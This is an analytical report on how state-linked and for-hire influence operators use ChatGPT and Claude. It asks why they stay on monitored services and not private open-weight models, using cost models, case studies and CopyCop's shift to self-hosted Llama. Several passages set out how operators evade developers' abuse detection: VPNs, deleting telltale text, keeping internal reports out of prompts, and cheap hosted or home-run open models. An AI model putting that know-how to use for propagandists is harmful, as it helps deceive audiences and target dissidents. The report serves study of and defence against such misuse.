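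The explanation fits Russian operators better, because Russia's chatbots are weaker. But these operators could still use a Chinese service, whose owner would have less reason than OpenAI to publicize Russian propaganda against the West.

### How much easier private models have become

Running a private model is much less awkward now than it was in 2023. Desktop programs can download an open-weight model and open it in a chat window, and the user has to type few commands or none. The models that fit on a home computer have also improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. An operator with a good gaming computer could probably produce short English comments this way after an afternoon's work.

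Renting has become simpler too. *ऑन-डिमांड जीपीयू किराए पर लें*, a Hindi sales page from the mainstream web hosting company Hostinger, advertises pay-as-you-go servers that can run open-weight models and are ready in about 30 seconds. A beginner may still need hours to make such a server useful, but a propaganda team that already rents space for fake news sites could now get a private model from the same kind of company.

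The easiest alternative is to let a third party run the model. LM Market Cap's *OpenAI API Pricing*, a price comparison page, lists OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at five cents per million tokens of output. At that rate, the 50,000 posts would cost about 50 cents, including prompts. The page also lists Sora as free, which contradicts OpenAI's own prices, so the exact figure may be wrong. The operator gives up some privacy, but many hosts offer a chat page or an API that is almost as easy to use as OpenAI's, and not all of them look for propaganda.

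Commercial chatbots can even help people switch to tools they run themselves. In another case from February 2026, likely Chinese users who were apparently trying to recruit Americans as sources wanted to run a face-swapping program on their own computer. They told ChatGPT that they were novices, uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications and asked for simple instructions. ChatGPT gave them instructions from the program's public documentation. A novice could get similar help with setting up an open-weight model. OpenAI would be able to see the request, but it would look like thousands of others from hobbyists.

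By late 2026, open software took only slightly more effort than a commercial chatbot for an operator who just needed text. The difference was larger for one who also wanted pictures, web searches and help with spreadsheets in the same place, because a team using open software had to put those tools together and fix them when they broke.

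## The view that contractors and careless staff make the choice

Even a small saving in effort can decide which chatbot someone uses if another person faces the consequences of getting caught. An official who orders a covert campaign may be held responsible when an American company publishes the details, while the person who typed the prompts may lose only an account. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another who has different interests and cannot easily monitor the work.

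### Who saves the time and who pays for exposure

The principal wants a certain number of posts, or a result such as an article in the foreign press, and probably doesn't care which software produces it. The operator chooses the software and, if paid by output, keeps whatever time it saves. If OpenAI finds the campaign, most of the political embarrassment falls on the principal, so the operator has less reason to value secrecy. The principal could forbid commercial chatbots, but the operator could easily break the rule undetected, because a finished post looks much the same whichever model wrote it.

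Let *s* be the value of the time a hosted model saves the operator each month compared with a private one, and let *q* be the monthly chance of exposure. Exposure costs the operator *k* and the principal *L*. A self-interested operator uses the hosted model when

*s* > *qk*,

but the two of them together come out ahead only when

*s* > *q*(*k* + *L*).

Suppose ChatGPT saves the operator ten hours a month at $5 an hour, so *s* is $50. Suppose also that the chance of exposure is 2% a month, and that exposure would cost the operator $500 in lost accounts and repeated work. The operator's expected loss is only $10 a month, so ChatGPT looks worthwhile to the operator. If exposure would also cost the principal the equivalent of $20,000, their combined expected loss is $410 a month, and the principal would much prefer a private model.

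The numbers are invented, but the argument does depend on how much exposure would cost the principal. With the same saving and the same risk, both would choose ChatGPT if exposure cost the principal less than $2,000. Convenience alone would then explain the choice, whoever made it.

The argument also holds only if *k* is small, and the way developers publish their findings tends to keep it small. OpenAI described the firm behind "Data Center Bandwagon" only as a private Chinese technology company, and a contractor that stays anonymous can keep its other clients. Developers do sometimes name the firm. OpenAI's May 2024 report named STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, as the company behind one operation, according to SC Media's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. But even a named contractor may not suffer much. Leaked files from Russia's Social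 Design Agency suggest that some contractors can convince their clients that being exposed is a sign of success.

### What "Dark Clark" told its superiors

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, has a section on internal reporting for both the Russian and the Iranian operation it covers. Both operations used AI heavily for internal reporting, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

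The Social Research Center was a supposed Latin American think tank whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that the Russian operators discussed wage scales, hiring and firing in reports they wrote with ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the center and were not just employees or observers.

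One report described a real success. The operators said that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Peru from a fake email address. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the address purported to belong to a regional education directorate. The operators claimed that some schools had then organized activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader hated in Poland because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra did report one such event. A Polish news story about it prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

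Most propagandists would be happy to report that. But according to CNA, these operators also asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents in the target countries that they could falsely take credit for. This does not help the propaganda, so the request makes sense only if the operators expected a reward for looking effective and their superior could not easily check what had caused a protest or scandal thousands of miles away. Answering it also requires recent local news, which a downloaded model doesn't have unless someone connects it to a search tool.

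People who exaggerate to their superiors may have another reason to prefer a commercial chatbot. A private model on the office network hides prompts from OpenAI, but managers there may be able to read them. An employee looking for other people's work to take credit for might worry more about the boss seeing those prompts than about OpenAI seeing them. This is speculation, since no published prompt mentions such a motive, and it would apply only where the superior controls the private model.

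The operators Linvill called "underlings" discussed wage scales and dismissals, so they had staff of their own. They were probably in the middle of a chain of command, and nobody outside it knows who was at the top. OpenAI named no Russian agency, but it noticed that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, "far more" than about any other Russian organization. Politology could have been their employer, a rival or a client they hoped to win. The operators behaved much as the principal-agent argument predicts, but without knowing who the principal was, it is impossible to say whether using ChatGPT went against the principal's wishes.

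### Firms and freelancers for hire

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", looks more like commercial work, and OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a firm running an influence campaign for hire. Its operators used VPNs and wrote their prompts in Persian. Moise (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*, reports that they pasted an English article into ChatGPT, asked for changes, checked the text against the target publication's rules and then had the model draft an email to the editor.

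Publishers ran the articles, but the social media comments typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. According to CNA, the operators measured their impact in internal reports using what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation", possibly to make themselves look more effective. A contractor whose client pays for results has an obvious reason to do that.

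The client is unknown. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that OpenAI could not establish whether the people involved were affiliated with the Iranian government. If the client was private, there may have been no official to embarrass, and the operator's interests may have differed little from the client's.

"Data Center Bandwagon" has the strongest evidence of a government contractor, because the users likely worked for a company that had provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports, which were largely about keeping fake accounts active. The report on Facebook recommended giving each account a believable daily life, mixing ordinary posts with paid advertisements, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice they were coordinated.

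Those accounts are the company's product. If Facebook removes one, the company loses weeks of work, whereas if OpenAI bans a ChatGPT account, the company needs a new login and any bad publicity falls mainly on its clients. The company planned carefully for Facebook removals but uploaded the plan to OpenAI. A contractor concerned mainly with its own losses would do this, but so would one that had never thought about OpenAI at all.

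It isn't clear that any client asked for posts about American data centers, since a Chinese province has no obvious interest in what Americans pay for electricity. The company may have chosen the subject to show initiative, or the provinces may have passed on national priorities. OpenAI says only that the activity fits a commercial ecosystem that supports the Chinese party-state's priorities for guiding public opinion.

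The "Trolling Stone" operation shows how such work passes from one person to another, although OpenAI reported no link to a state. Its users generated articles and comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They also attacked the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The activity came from at least three countries.

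The hired user in Pakistan had a quota of 20 posts a day from each fake account. Someone running ten accounts would have to publish 200 posts a day. Writing them by hand at three minutes each would take ten hours, while checking a model's drafts at one minute each would take under three and a half. The quota gave the user a reason to save time but not to make the posts popular, and typical Facebook posts from the operation got single-digit engagement.

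But the Russian-speaking users were no more discreet. One of them had ChatGPT translate instructions on how to make fake accounts look convincing, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. This user was evidently passing orders down the chain. If people were more careful the closer they were to the client, the sender should have been more careful than the recipient, but there is no sign of that here.

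The commercial network of more than 100 personas that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which also had no established link to a state, is another case that does not fit this view well. A ban could have disrupted the service for all of its clients at once, so the operator had much more to lose than a freelancer on a single job. That should have made it more cautious, yet it built the business around a model whose developer could monitor its use. The risk may have seemed remote because Anthropic had not yet published a threat report.

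### Whom the operators were hiding from

Carelessness and divided interests are separate explanations. An official can be careless even if he would suffer all the consequences of exposure, and a contractor who considers the risk carefully can decide that ChatGPT is worth it.

It is easy to find signs of carelessness. Users uploaded work reports, pasted in a manager's instructions and described their own accounts as a "water army". Sometimes the audience could see the mistake. SC Media describes a Telegram comment from the Russian "Bad Grammar" network in which the model said it could not play "a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". A person or program had posted the refusal as if it were the requested comment.

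But many of the same operations took precautions, some of them quite elaborate.

| Precaution | Operation | Whom it could mislead | What OpenAI could still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Both June 2026 groups, "Dark Clark", "Bogus Bylines" | OpenAI's regional block | The prompts, and often their language |
| Removing em-dashes | "No Bell", "Trolling Stone" | Editors and readers | The text as the model first wrote it |
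| Hiding traces of Russian | Burke Institute | Readers | The request to hide them |
| Content that meets Meta's guidelines | "Trolling Stone" | Facebook and Instagram | The request to meet them |
| Backup accounts and separated activity | "Data Center Bandwagon" | Facebook | The plan |
| Invented Western journalists | "Bogus Bylines" | Editors and readers | The drafts and the pitches |

Of these precautions, only the VPN helps operators hide from OpenAI, and users in China, Russia and Iran need one to log in at all. The others help operators avoid detection by readers, editors and social media platforms. Some even help OpenAI, because a user who asks ChatGPT to remove every trace of Russian from a text gives the company a reason to investigate the account.

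This suggests that the operators saw ChatGPT as office software. People open confidential memos in a word processor because they don't expect its maker to read them. Influence operators have also spent years learning to evade Facebook and X, which routinely remove their accounts, but have had much less time to get used to an AI company watching them.

Their precautions against platforms were not always good either, and some operators may simply be bad at hiding. Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the "Bogus Bylines" personas, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but X's account information showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's placed the account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A "Trolling Stone" Facebook page called "El Horizonte" gave an editorial address in Argentina, while Facebook listed its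 managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

Missing precautions are more informative when they would have been easy to take. Someone who had knowingly accepted the risk of OpenAI or Anthropic reading their work for convenience would still have taken the easy ones. Some of Anthropic's Iranian users left an institution's name in a document's footer, though deleting it takes a few seconds. The "Dark Clark" operators could have asked for help with a paragraph about wages without naming the Social Research Center. Either these users didn't think about the developer or they didn't believe that exposure would matter much.

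Each threat report OpenAI publishes makes it harder to believe that propagandists don't know the company looks for them. By October 2026, it had been publishing these reports for over two and a half years. An earlier report had already covered "Stop News", apparently the work of a Russian marketing company, when OpenAI caught the operation again in 2025. Its operators had every reason to know that OpenAI investigates influence operations, so indifference explains their return better than ignorance. They had also been using other companies' AI tools to make videos, so losing ChatGPT would not have stopped all their work.

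Threat reports also make operators look more careless than they are, because careless people are easier to catch. As an invented example, suppose one operator in five pastes internal documents into a hosted model, and that doing so makes discovery five times as likely. About 56% of the operators caught would then have pasted in internal documents, which is close to the published record, where at least eight of the fifteen state-linked cases involved such documents. The typical operator using a hosted model could therefore be much more discreet than the people in the reports.

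### Officials who used the same chatbots

Contractors or firms for hire appear in four of the fifteen state-linked cases, and people who worked for state bodies or had ties to them appear in at least as many. The Iranian propaganda bodies and the Russian state outlets had their own people using Claude. If contractors were the main reason for staying on monitored models, state employees should rarely appear in the record. The users were also not all junior. The main "Fish Food" user, for example, worked on Rybar's sales proposals.

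However, government offices also have principals and agents. A police officer may want to finish a report quickly, while a minister may want to avoid a scandal. The user behind the "cyber special operations" reports is the best example. According to OpenAI, the user's updates described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documentation, mostly with locally run open-weight models. If that is accurate, the organization already had private tools for the kind of paperwork that this user took to ChatGPT.

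This published case comes closest to showing an employee bypassing the office's own system, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI could not confirm that the local models existed. According to the one monthly report that named them, the province's teams had "experimented" with them, so this user may not have had access to a working version.

The user also had reason to want well-written reports, because the work they described was not going well. According to one update, fewer than 150 of at least 50,000 posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. In another, the user quoted a security official on an attempt to get a social media account removed with forged documents from an American county court. The official said the attempt had not been carried through but showed potential.

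The principal-agent argument has a harder time explaining the Claude manual that a Chinese state security bureau wrote for its staff, because the manual can't have been one employee's secret shortcut. The bureau may itself be an agent of Beijing that cares less than Beijing does about an international embarrassment. But every official answers to someone, and if each level of government can count as the careless agent of the level above, no case could count against the argument.

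To test this view, investigators would need to know what the principal wanted. If a ministry had paid for the subscriptions, or a tender had specified ChatGPT, the principal would have accepted the risk. If an office had banned foreign chatbots and its staff had used them secretly, the view would be correct for that office. None of the published accounts of the fifteen cases includes either kind of evidence.

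### Contractors who avoid monitored models

Some organizations that produce propaganda for others have their own tools. The Chinese company GoLaxy has its own technology, and the Russian network CopyCop has used a Llama model. So being a contractor doesn't by itself make someone choose ChatGPT.

The two inequalities suggest that small, temporary contractors should be the last to leave hosted models. A large firm with several government clients could lose all of them if one operation became public under its name, so its *k* is high. A technician can also set up one private model for all its clients, so a hosted model saves little time per job (*s* is small). A freelancer on a three-month contract has less to lose and nobody to do the setup. "Trolling Stone" and its hired user in Pakistan fit this pattern, but the operator that ran over 100 personas on Claude doesn't.

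A principal can also change contractors' incentives by providing a private model and requiring them to use it, or by refusing to pay for any operation that ends up in a threat report. Enforcing either rule would take some effort, and a principal would bother only if exposure did real damage.

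## What being caught costs an operator

How surprising it is that operators keep using ChatGPT also depends on what they lose when they are caught. If an operator caught by OpenAI has to do little more than open a new account, using ChatGPT is a sensible choice. If the losses are large, the operators who stay must be underestimating the risk, or someone else must be bearing the losses.

### When the risk is worth taking

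An operator does better to stay on a hosted model as long as

*qK* < *F/T* + *v*.

Here *q* is the monthly chance of exposure and *K* is the loss exposure would cause whoever chooses the model. Moving to a private model costs *F* once, which the operator can spread over the *T* months it expects to use that model. The monthly value of the quality and time it gives up by moving is *v*. Only exposure by the developer counts towards *q*, since a social media platform can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote their posts.

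The table applies the rule to a small contractor on a one-year job and to an intelligence service. All the numbers are invented.

| | Contractor | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure per month | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of exposure | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss per month | $40 | $40,000 |
| Setting up a private model, spread over a year | $50 a month | $5,000 a month |
| Lost quality and time | $100 a month | $3,000 a month |
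| Total cost of leaving | $150 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Better choice | Stay | Leave |

Exposure would cost the contractor $2,000, counting new accounts and some disruption. It would cost the intelligence service $2 million, counting a ruined front organization, new cover for staff and some diplomatic trouble. The contractor should stop using monitored chatbots only if exposure would cost it more than $7,500. The intelligence service should keep using them only if the chance of exposure is below 0.4% a month, or about 5% a year.

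Operators act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk. An operator who has never heard of a threat report will assume *q* is near zero and keep using the chatbot however large *K* is. Continued use therefore doesn't prove that exposure does little harm to the operator.

### Musser's model

Musser (2023) tried to quantify this choice in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Like Goldstein and colleagues' 2023 paper, which Musser also worked on, the model starts by comparing writing posts with reviewing a machine's drafts. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian troll farms. Musser assumed that people review drafts two to ten times as fast as they write posts, and that each draft costs between $0.0006 and $0.024 to generate. Musser then ran the model on 10,000 random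 combinations of values from these ranges.

On average, a language model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, it saved about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them. The 95% interval for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Musser then added monitoring. Each draft has a chance *λ* of leading to detection, and each detection carries a penalty *P*. If the only alternative was to write by hand, a developer would have to catch about one draft in 25 to drive propagandists away completely. But they can also fall back on an open-weight model. As in the earlier formula, let *c* be the cost of generating a draft, *w* the hourly wage and *r* the number of drafts a person reviews in an hour. If *p*₁ is the usable share of the hosted model's drafts and *p*₂ that of the open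 model's, the hosted one remains cheaper while

*λP* < (*c* + *w/r*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂.

An operator should switch to an open model when the expected penalty per draft exceeds what the better commercial model saves per draft. If the open model is 90% as good, that saving is about 1.1 cents at Musser's average values. Musser set the penalty at half an hour to two hours of work, or $6.84 on average, which is roughly what it takes to open a new account. The operator should therefore switch once the developer catches it more than about once in 600 drafts. Until it switches, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

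Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher maximum, $740,000, for two models even closer in quality (75% and 70% usable). That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives only about $100,000 for that pair at average values. Either way, monitoring costs propagandists little in the model because they can escape it cheaply, which gives them no reason to ignore it and stay.

For a small campaign, the cost of setting up the open model can outweigh the savings. Musser supposed that an operator could spend $600 retraining an open model to match the hosted one. With a detection rate of one in 1,000 drafts, that paid off only beyond roughly 130,000 posts, so the 50,000-post campaign described earlier would have been too small.

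Several of these assumptions are out of date. Musser was writing six months before OpenAI's first threat report, and the $6.84 includes nothing for publicity, a lost client or a ruined front. If a developer catches an operator once in 50,000 drafts and the open model is 90% as good, the operator should switch to the open model when being caught costs more than about $560, or $1,160 if setting up costs another $600. Either amount is far more than the price of a new account but much less than that of a new front organization.

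The quality gap has also narrowed. Where an open model writes short comments as well as a hosted one, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any penalty justifies leaving the hosted model once the private one is running. A fixed chance of detection per draft poorly describes how OpenAI works, because one status report can reveal more about an operation than a thousand comments do. Cheaper tokens matter less, since wages made up most of the cost even at 2023 prices.

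Under the updated model, most large operators have a stronger reason to leave monitored chatbots than they had in 2023, but some sizeable ones still use ChatGPT. Musser partly expected this. Musser writes that it is unclear whether propagandists look for the cheapest method or settle for one that is good enough, citing deepfakes as an example. Analysts in 2018 predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes, but fake images became common only when the tools became easy to use.

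### Networks that came back

OpenAI exposed "Stop News" in October 2024. By January 2025, the operation's TikTok channel was showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning another set of the operation's accounts, which were again supplying content to websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain.

The operators had changed some of their methods. They asked ChatGPT for far fewer images than before, and the French agency VIGINUM also noticed a sharp fall in AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. They had ChatGPT write video scripts instead, and used other companies' tools to make the videos. They seem to have spread their work over more services because they were exposed, but they still came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had caught them.

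The operation had little audience to lose. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and videos on its YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views. OpenAI also lowered the operation's Breakout Scale rating from Three to Two because researchers had found that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. That change corrected a rating that had been too high and doesn't measure damage from the exposure. The same users were also writing advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites, and a marketing firm with other customers can survive a ban fairly easily.

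Two developers caught another operator. According to Nimmo and colleagues, the network that Anthropic exposed in March 2025, which ran over 100 personas on Claude, was linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. That earlier disruption makes it harder to argue that the operator was unaware of monitoring. Nobody has said whether the actor moved to Claude after the ban or was already using it. If it moved, it responded to exposure by choosing another company that could read its prompts.

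A ban doesn't necessarily stop the posting either. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a likely Chinese network that attacked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and Hong Kong's democracy activists. The news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network on X, still operating after it had lost its ChatGPT accounts. In 2026, an X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" case posted images of Marcos that "Nine–emdash Line" accounts had shared earlier, but OpenAI did not consider this proof of a connection.

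These cases show that some operators can continue after a ban, but they can't show how many do. If a network gave up after its first exposure, investigators would have no later activity to find.

### Charges, sanctions and seized websites

Governments can impose much heavier penalties than a developer can. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. More than two years later, the ChatGPT user behind the "cyber special operations" reports was still describing similar tactics and a staff of hundreds. The charges may have made foreign travel risky for those officers, but they evidently did not end the program.

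Sanctions did not stop Rybar from looking for business. OpenAI cites September 2025 research whose title already describes the actor behind one of Rybar's outlets as "sanctioned", yet Rybar's people were still drafting plans for paid campaigns in Africa. OpenAI found no sign that the campaigns took place. The sanctions may have deterred clients, or there may never have been any.

The best-documented attempt to disrupt a Russian operation targeted Doppelganger, which has cloned the websites of news outlets such as Der Spiegel and The Washington Post since 2022 and planted false stories on the copies. A Moscow contractor, the Social Design Agency, runs it with another firm, Struktura. In September 2024 the Justice Department moved to seize some of its websites and published an affidavit with internal documents.

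DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that when the operators lost a web address, they reopened the site under the same name with a different ending, such as ".so" in place of ".media". Many of the 48 addresses in the data date from two bursts of registration, in mid-2022 and September 2024. The second burst may have been meant to replace seized sites, prepare for the American election, or both. DomainTools was still tracking the operators' campaigns in May 2026, according to its *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026). Short-lived addresses with unusual endings are cheap, so the operators probably lose more time than money when one is seized.

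None of these penalties began with a chatbot developer reading prompts. The published accounts of the fifteen state-linked cases mention no prosecution, new sanction or canceled contract that resulted from a developer's report. Developers usually publish soon after a ban, so such consequences could still follow. OpenAI also gave the authorities information about both of its October 2026 cases, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

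Diplomatic damage probably varies with the state and with how firmly a report identifies it. OpenAI named no agency behind "Dark Clark", which makes it easy for Russia to deny involvement. Anthropic named three Iranian institutions, but Iran was at war with the United States in 2026 and had little American goodwill left to lose. The United Arab Emirates had more at stake, because it is a partner of many Western governments and the user whom Anthropic tied to its officials was profiling members of the European Parliament. Minor consequences are a poor explanation for that case, so the user must have thought discovery unlikely or not thought about it.

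### What a few prompts can give away

A developer's report can do much more damage when users have described their own operation. Through one account, OpenAI learned of over 100 tactics that Chinese police teams claimed to have used against critics, and it matched several of them to public evidence. The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and one did circulate in August 2023. The user also described fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, and OpenAI found five that impersonated a critic called Hui Bo, all created on the same day. Platforms now know what to look for, and other dissidents can be warier of officials who contact them, since the user claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officers.

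"Dark Clark" may have lost more. Its work reports led OpenAI to the Social Research Center. According to CNA, OpenAI considered the center the most complex front it had disrupted since it began reporting. Once the center's local researchers find out who they work for, the operators will need a new name, website and staff. In the Burke Institute case, promotional posts also led OpenAI to a fake think tank whose website was written without ChatGPT.

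Even this loss may not be enough to discourage a repeat. According to the NPR story carried by KJZZ, OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm that interfered in the 2016 American election. Six years later, Russian operators still thought a front with real, unwitting contributors was worth building.

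Operators can also lower *K* without leaving ChatGPT. If they used it only for comments and wrote their work reports by hand, they would still lose some accounts in a ban, but the ban would reveal much less about who they were. If this cut the cost of exposure for the intelligence service in the table from $2 million to $200,000, its expected loss would fall to $4,000 a month, and staying would become the better choice. For operators with a front to protect, pasting in internal documents is therefore much harder to justify than using ChatGPT at all.

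### Clients who may like the publicity

Some operators may not see exposure as harmful. The evidence comes from about 3,000 internal Social Design Agency files that an anonymous source gave to German and Estonian journalists in August 2024. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video from the leak in which the project's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits at a computer in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while the boast "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" appears on screen.

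Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them on a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He found that the agency collected press coverage of its own exposure, listing 163 articles in one spreadsheet. In some reports, the agency boasted of being exposed before it gave any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of the video it made for Russia's presidential administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger.

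Rid's explanation is that the agency's most important audience was its client. Likes and shares were weak grounds for requesting more money, and neither the agency nor its client could easily measure a change in foreign opinion. An article by a worried journalist in a Western newspaper was better proof that somebody had noticed. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the leaked files in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They found that people had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

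The agency's own statistics certainly can't be relied on without outside evidence. Citing the leak, CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the agency produced 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024. According to Rid, it employed slightly over 100 people. Each employee would have had to post about 2,800 comments a day, or one every ten seconds of an eight-hour shift. Rid thought the logs showed people doing the work by hand, so the total probably includes automated copies or is inflated.

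If publicity wins a contractor a larger budget, *K* is negative, and being caught is a reason to stay on ChatGPT. But the files show only what the agency told the Kremlin, and officials there may not have believed it. A contractor whose operation keeps getting exposed has an incentive to present exposure as success. Doppelganger's survival into 2026 suggests that somebody was still paying for it, though perhaps not because of the publicity. Cardiff University's *Putin's 'Little Grey Men'* (2024) found that a few Russian political technologists, the consultants who design such campaigns, were gaining status and wealth from state work. A reputation for alarming the West may be an asset in that market, but it is less obvious why a Chinese police department would want one.

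Rid also distinguished articles that portray an operation as powerful, which can help it raise money, from takedowns of its websites and accounts, which make its work harder. He thought the leak itself had probably embarrassed the agency in front of its funders. OpenAI's reports could help or hurt an operator. Few contractors would want to show a client that their campaign rated a One. A Five is a much better advertisement, but the report that gave "Dark Clark" its Five also revealed that the operators had taken credit for other people's work. A superior who read the whole report would learn that the staff had been lying, which could do them more harm than any ban.

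Rid found only one reference to generative AI in the files, a June 2023 memo with instructions for staff to run memes through "GPT Chat" in the style of Monet, Gauguin and others. There is decent evidence that one Russian contractor tried to benefit from exposure in the press, but no evidence that it chose its AI tools with exposure in mind.

### Measuring the cost

The most useful evidence would be the share of banned networks that return, and which services they use. If exposure does operators little harm, most should be back on a monitored service within months. They should seldom return if exposure does them serious harm and they had not known about the monitoring, because they would have learned of it from the ban and the published report.

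Current figures give only a minimum for the share of caught networks that return. Of the 40 or so networks that OpenAI had reported by October 2025, at least two, "Stop News" and "A2Z", were caught again. That is a detected return rate of around 5%, but if developers spot only one returning network in four, the true rate would be about 20%. Developers also lose sight of networks whether they quit or move to private models. Social media platforms could help to tell these cases apart by checking whether the same accounts were still posting six months after a ban.

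Developers could also measure how much publicizing a ban adds to its effect. They already publicize some cases and not others, so they could compare how often the operators in each group return. The comparison would be rough because developers tend to publicize the more notable cases, whose operators may be better funded and more persistent.

The best evidence of what exposure does to principals would be financial. A leaked budget could show whether a client cut a contractor's pay after a threat report, renewed the contract as usual or raised its pay. An order to stop using foreign chatbots soon after a report would show that someone in charge thought exposure had become too damaging.

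## Operators who already run open-weight models

A few propagandists already seem to run models that no developer can monitor. If they all have something that the operators on ChatGPT and Claude lack, that would help explain why those operators haven't switched. The most useful case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, because it apparently started with an OpenAI model and later switched to private ones.

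### DCWeekly and its OpenAI model

An early site in the network, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington news outlet with a staff of invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied most of its articles almost word for word from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, replacing the source's name with their own site's. This ordinary news made the site look real while it published over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its invented story about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

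On September 20, 2023, the operators stopped copying articles and began publishing reworded versions that kept the source's facts, quotations and pictures. One article from that day included a stray note that it had been generated by "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". The note is good but not conclusive evidence, because models sometimes misidentify themselves and the operators could have reached OpenAI's model through another company.

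In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the sudden switch to measure the model's effect on the site. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. For the earlier level, they used the busier period before DCWeekly slowed down, because using the two slow months just before the switch would have exaggerated the gain.

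They also looked at the range of subjects. For each article, they estimated the share *p*ᵢ of the text that dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text covers more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper describes this as almost double. The average measures how mixed a typical article was, so it is only a rough guide to how many subjects the whole site covered. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staff.

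More stray notes showed that the operators had told the model to be cynical about the American government and NATO, and to favor Donald Trump and the Republicans over Joe Biden and the Democrats. The model also scored possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. If the model was OpenAI's, a commercial model was doing slanted political work in 2023 without many visible refusals.

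The BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023. Within months, several very similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities.

### CopyCop's private servers

In May and June 2024, Recorded Future described the network, which was then using language models to rewrite news on a large scale. The company attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. It thinks he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

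In October 2024, the Washington Post reported links between Dougan and the GRU. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the Post and the US Treasury both say that the GRU helped pay for servers where Dougan runs language models. If so, CopyCop moved to private models within 13 months of DCWeekly's switch to AI, though nobody has published a more exact date.

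Recorded Future added evidence of its own in September 2025. The table separates what its researchers saw or heard from what they concluded.

| Date | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dougan tells a Moscow roundtable about asking the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models, and mentions an "uncensored" Llama | CopyCop uses an uncensored Llama model |
| February 2025 | An article on a CopyCop site includes a model's remark that its knowledge ends in January 2023 | The model belongs to the small Llama 3 family, whose training data end at about that time |
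| March 2025 | A login page for a private chat service appears on a site tied to Dougan | Dougan or colleagues use it to talk to their own models |
| June 2025 | Dougan tells French media that the work doesn't rely on commercial services, and a script on screen calls software for running models privately | The same setup writes CopyCop's articles |

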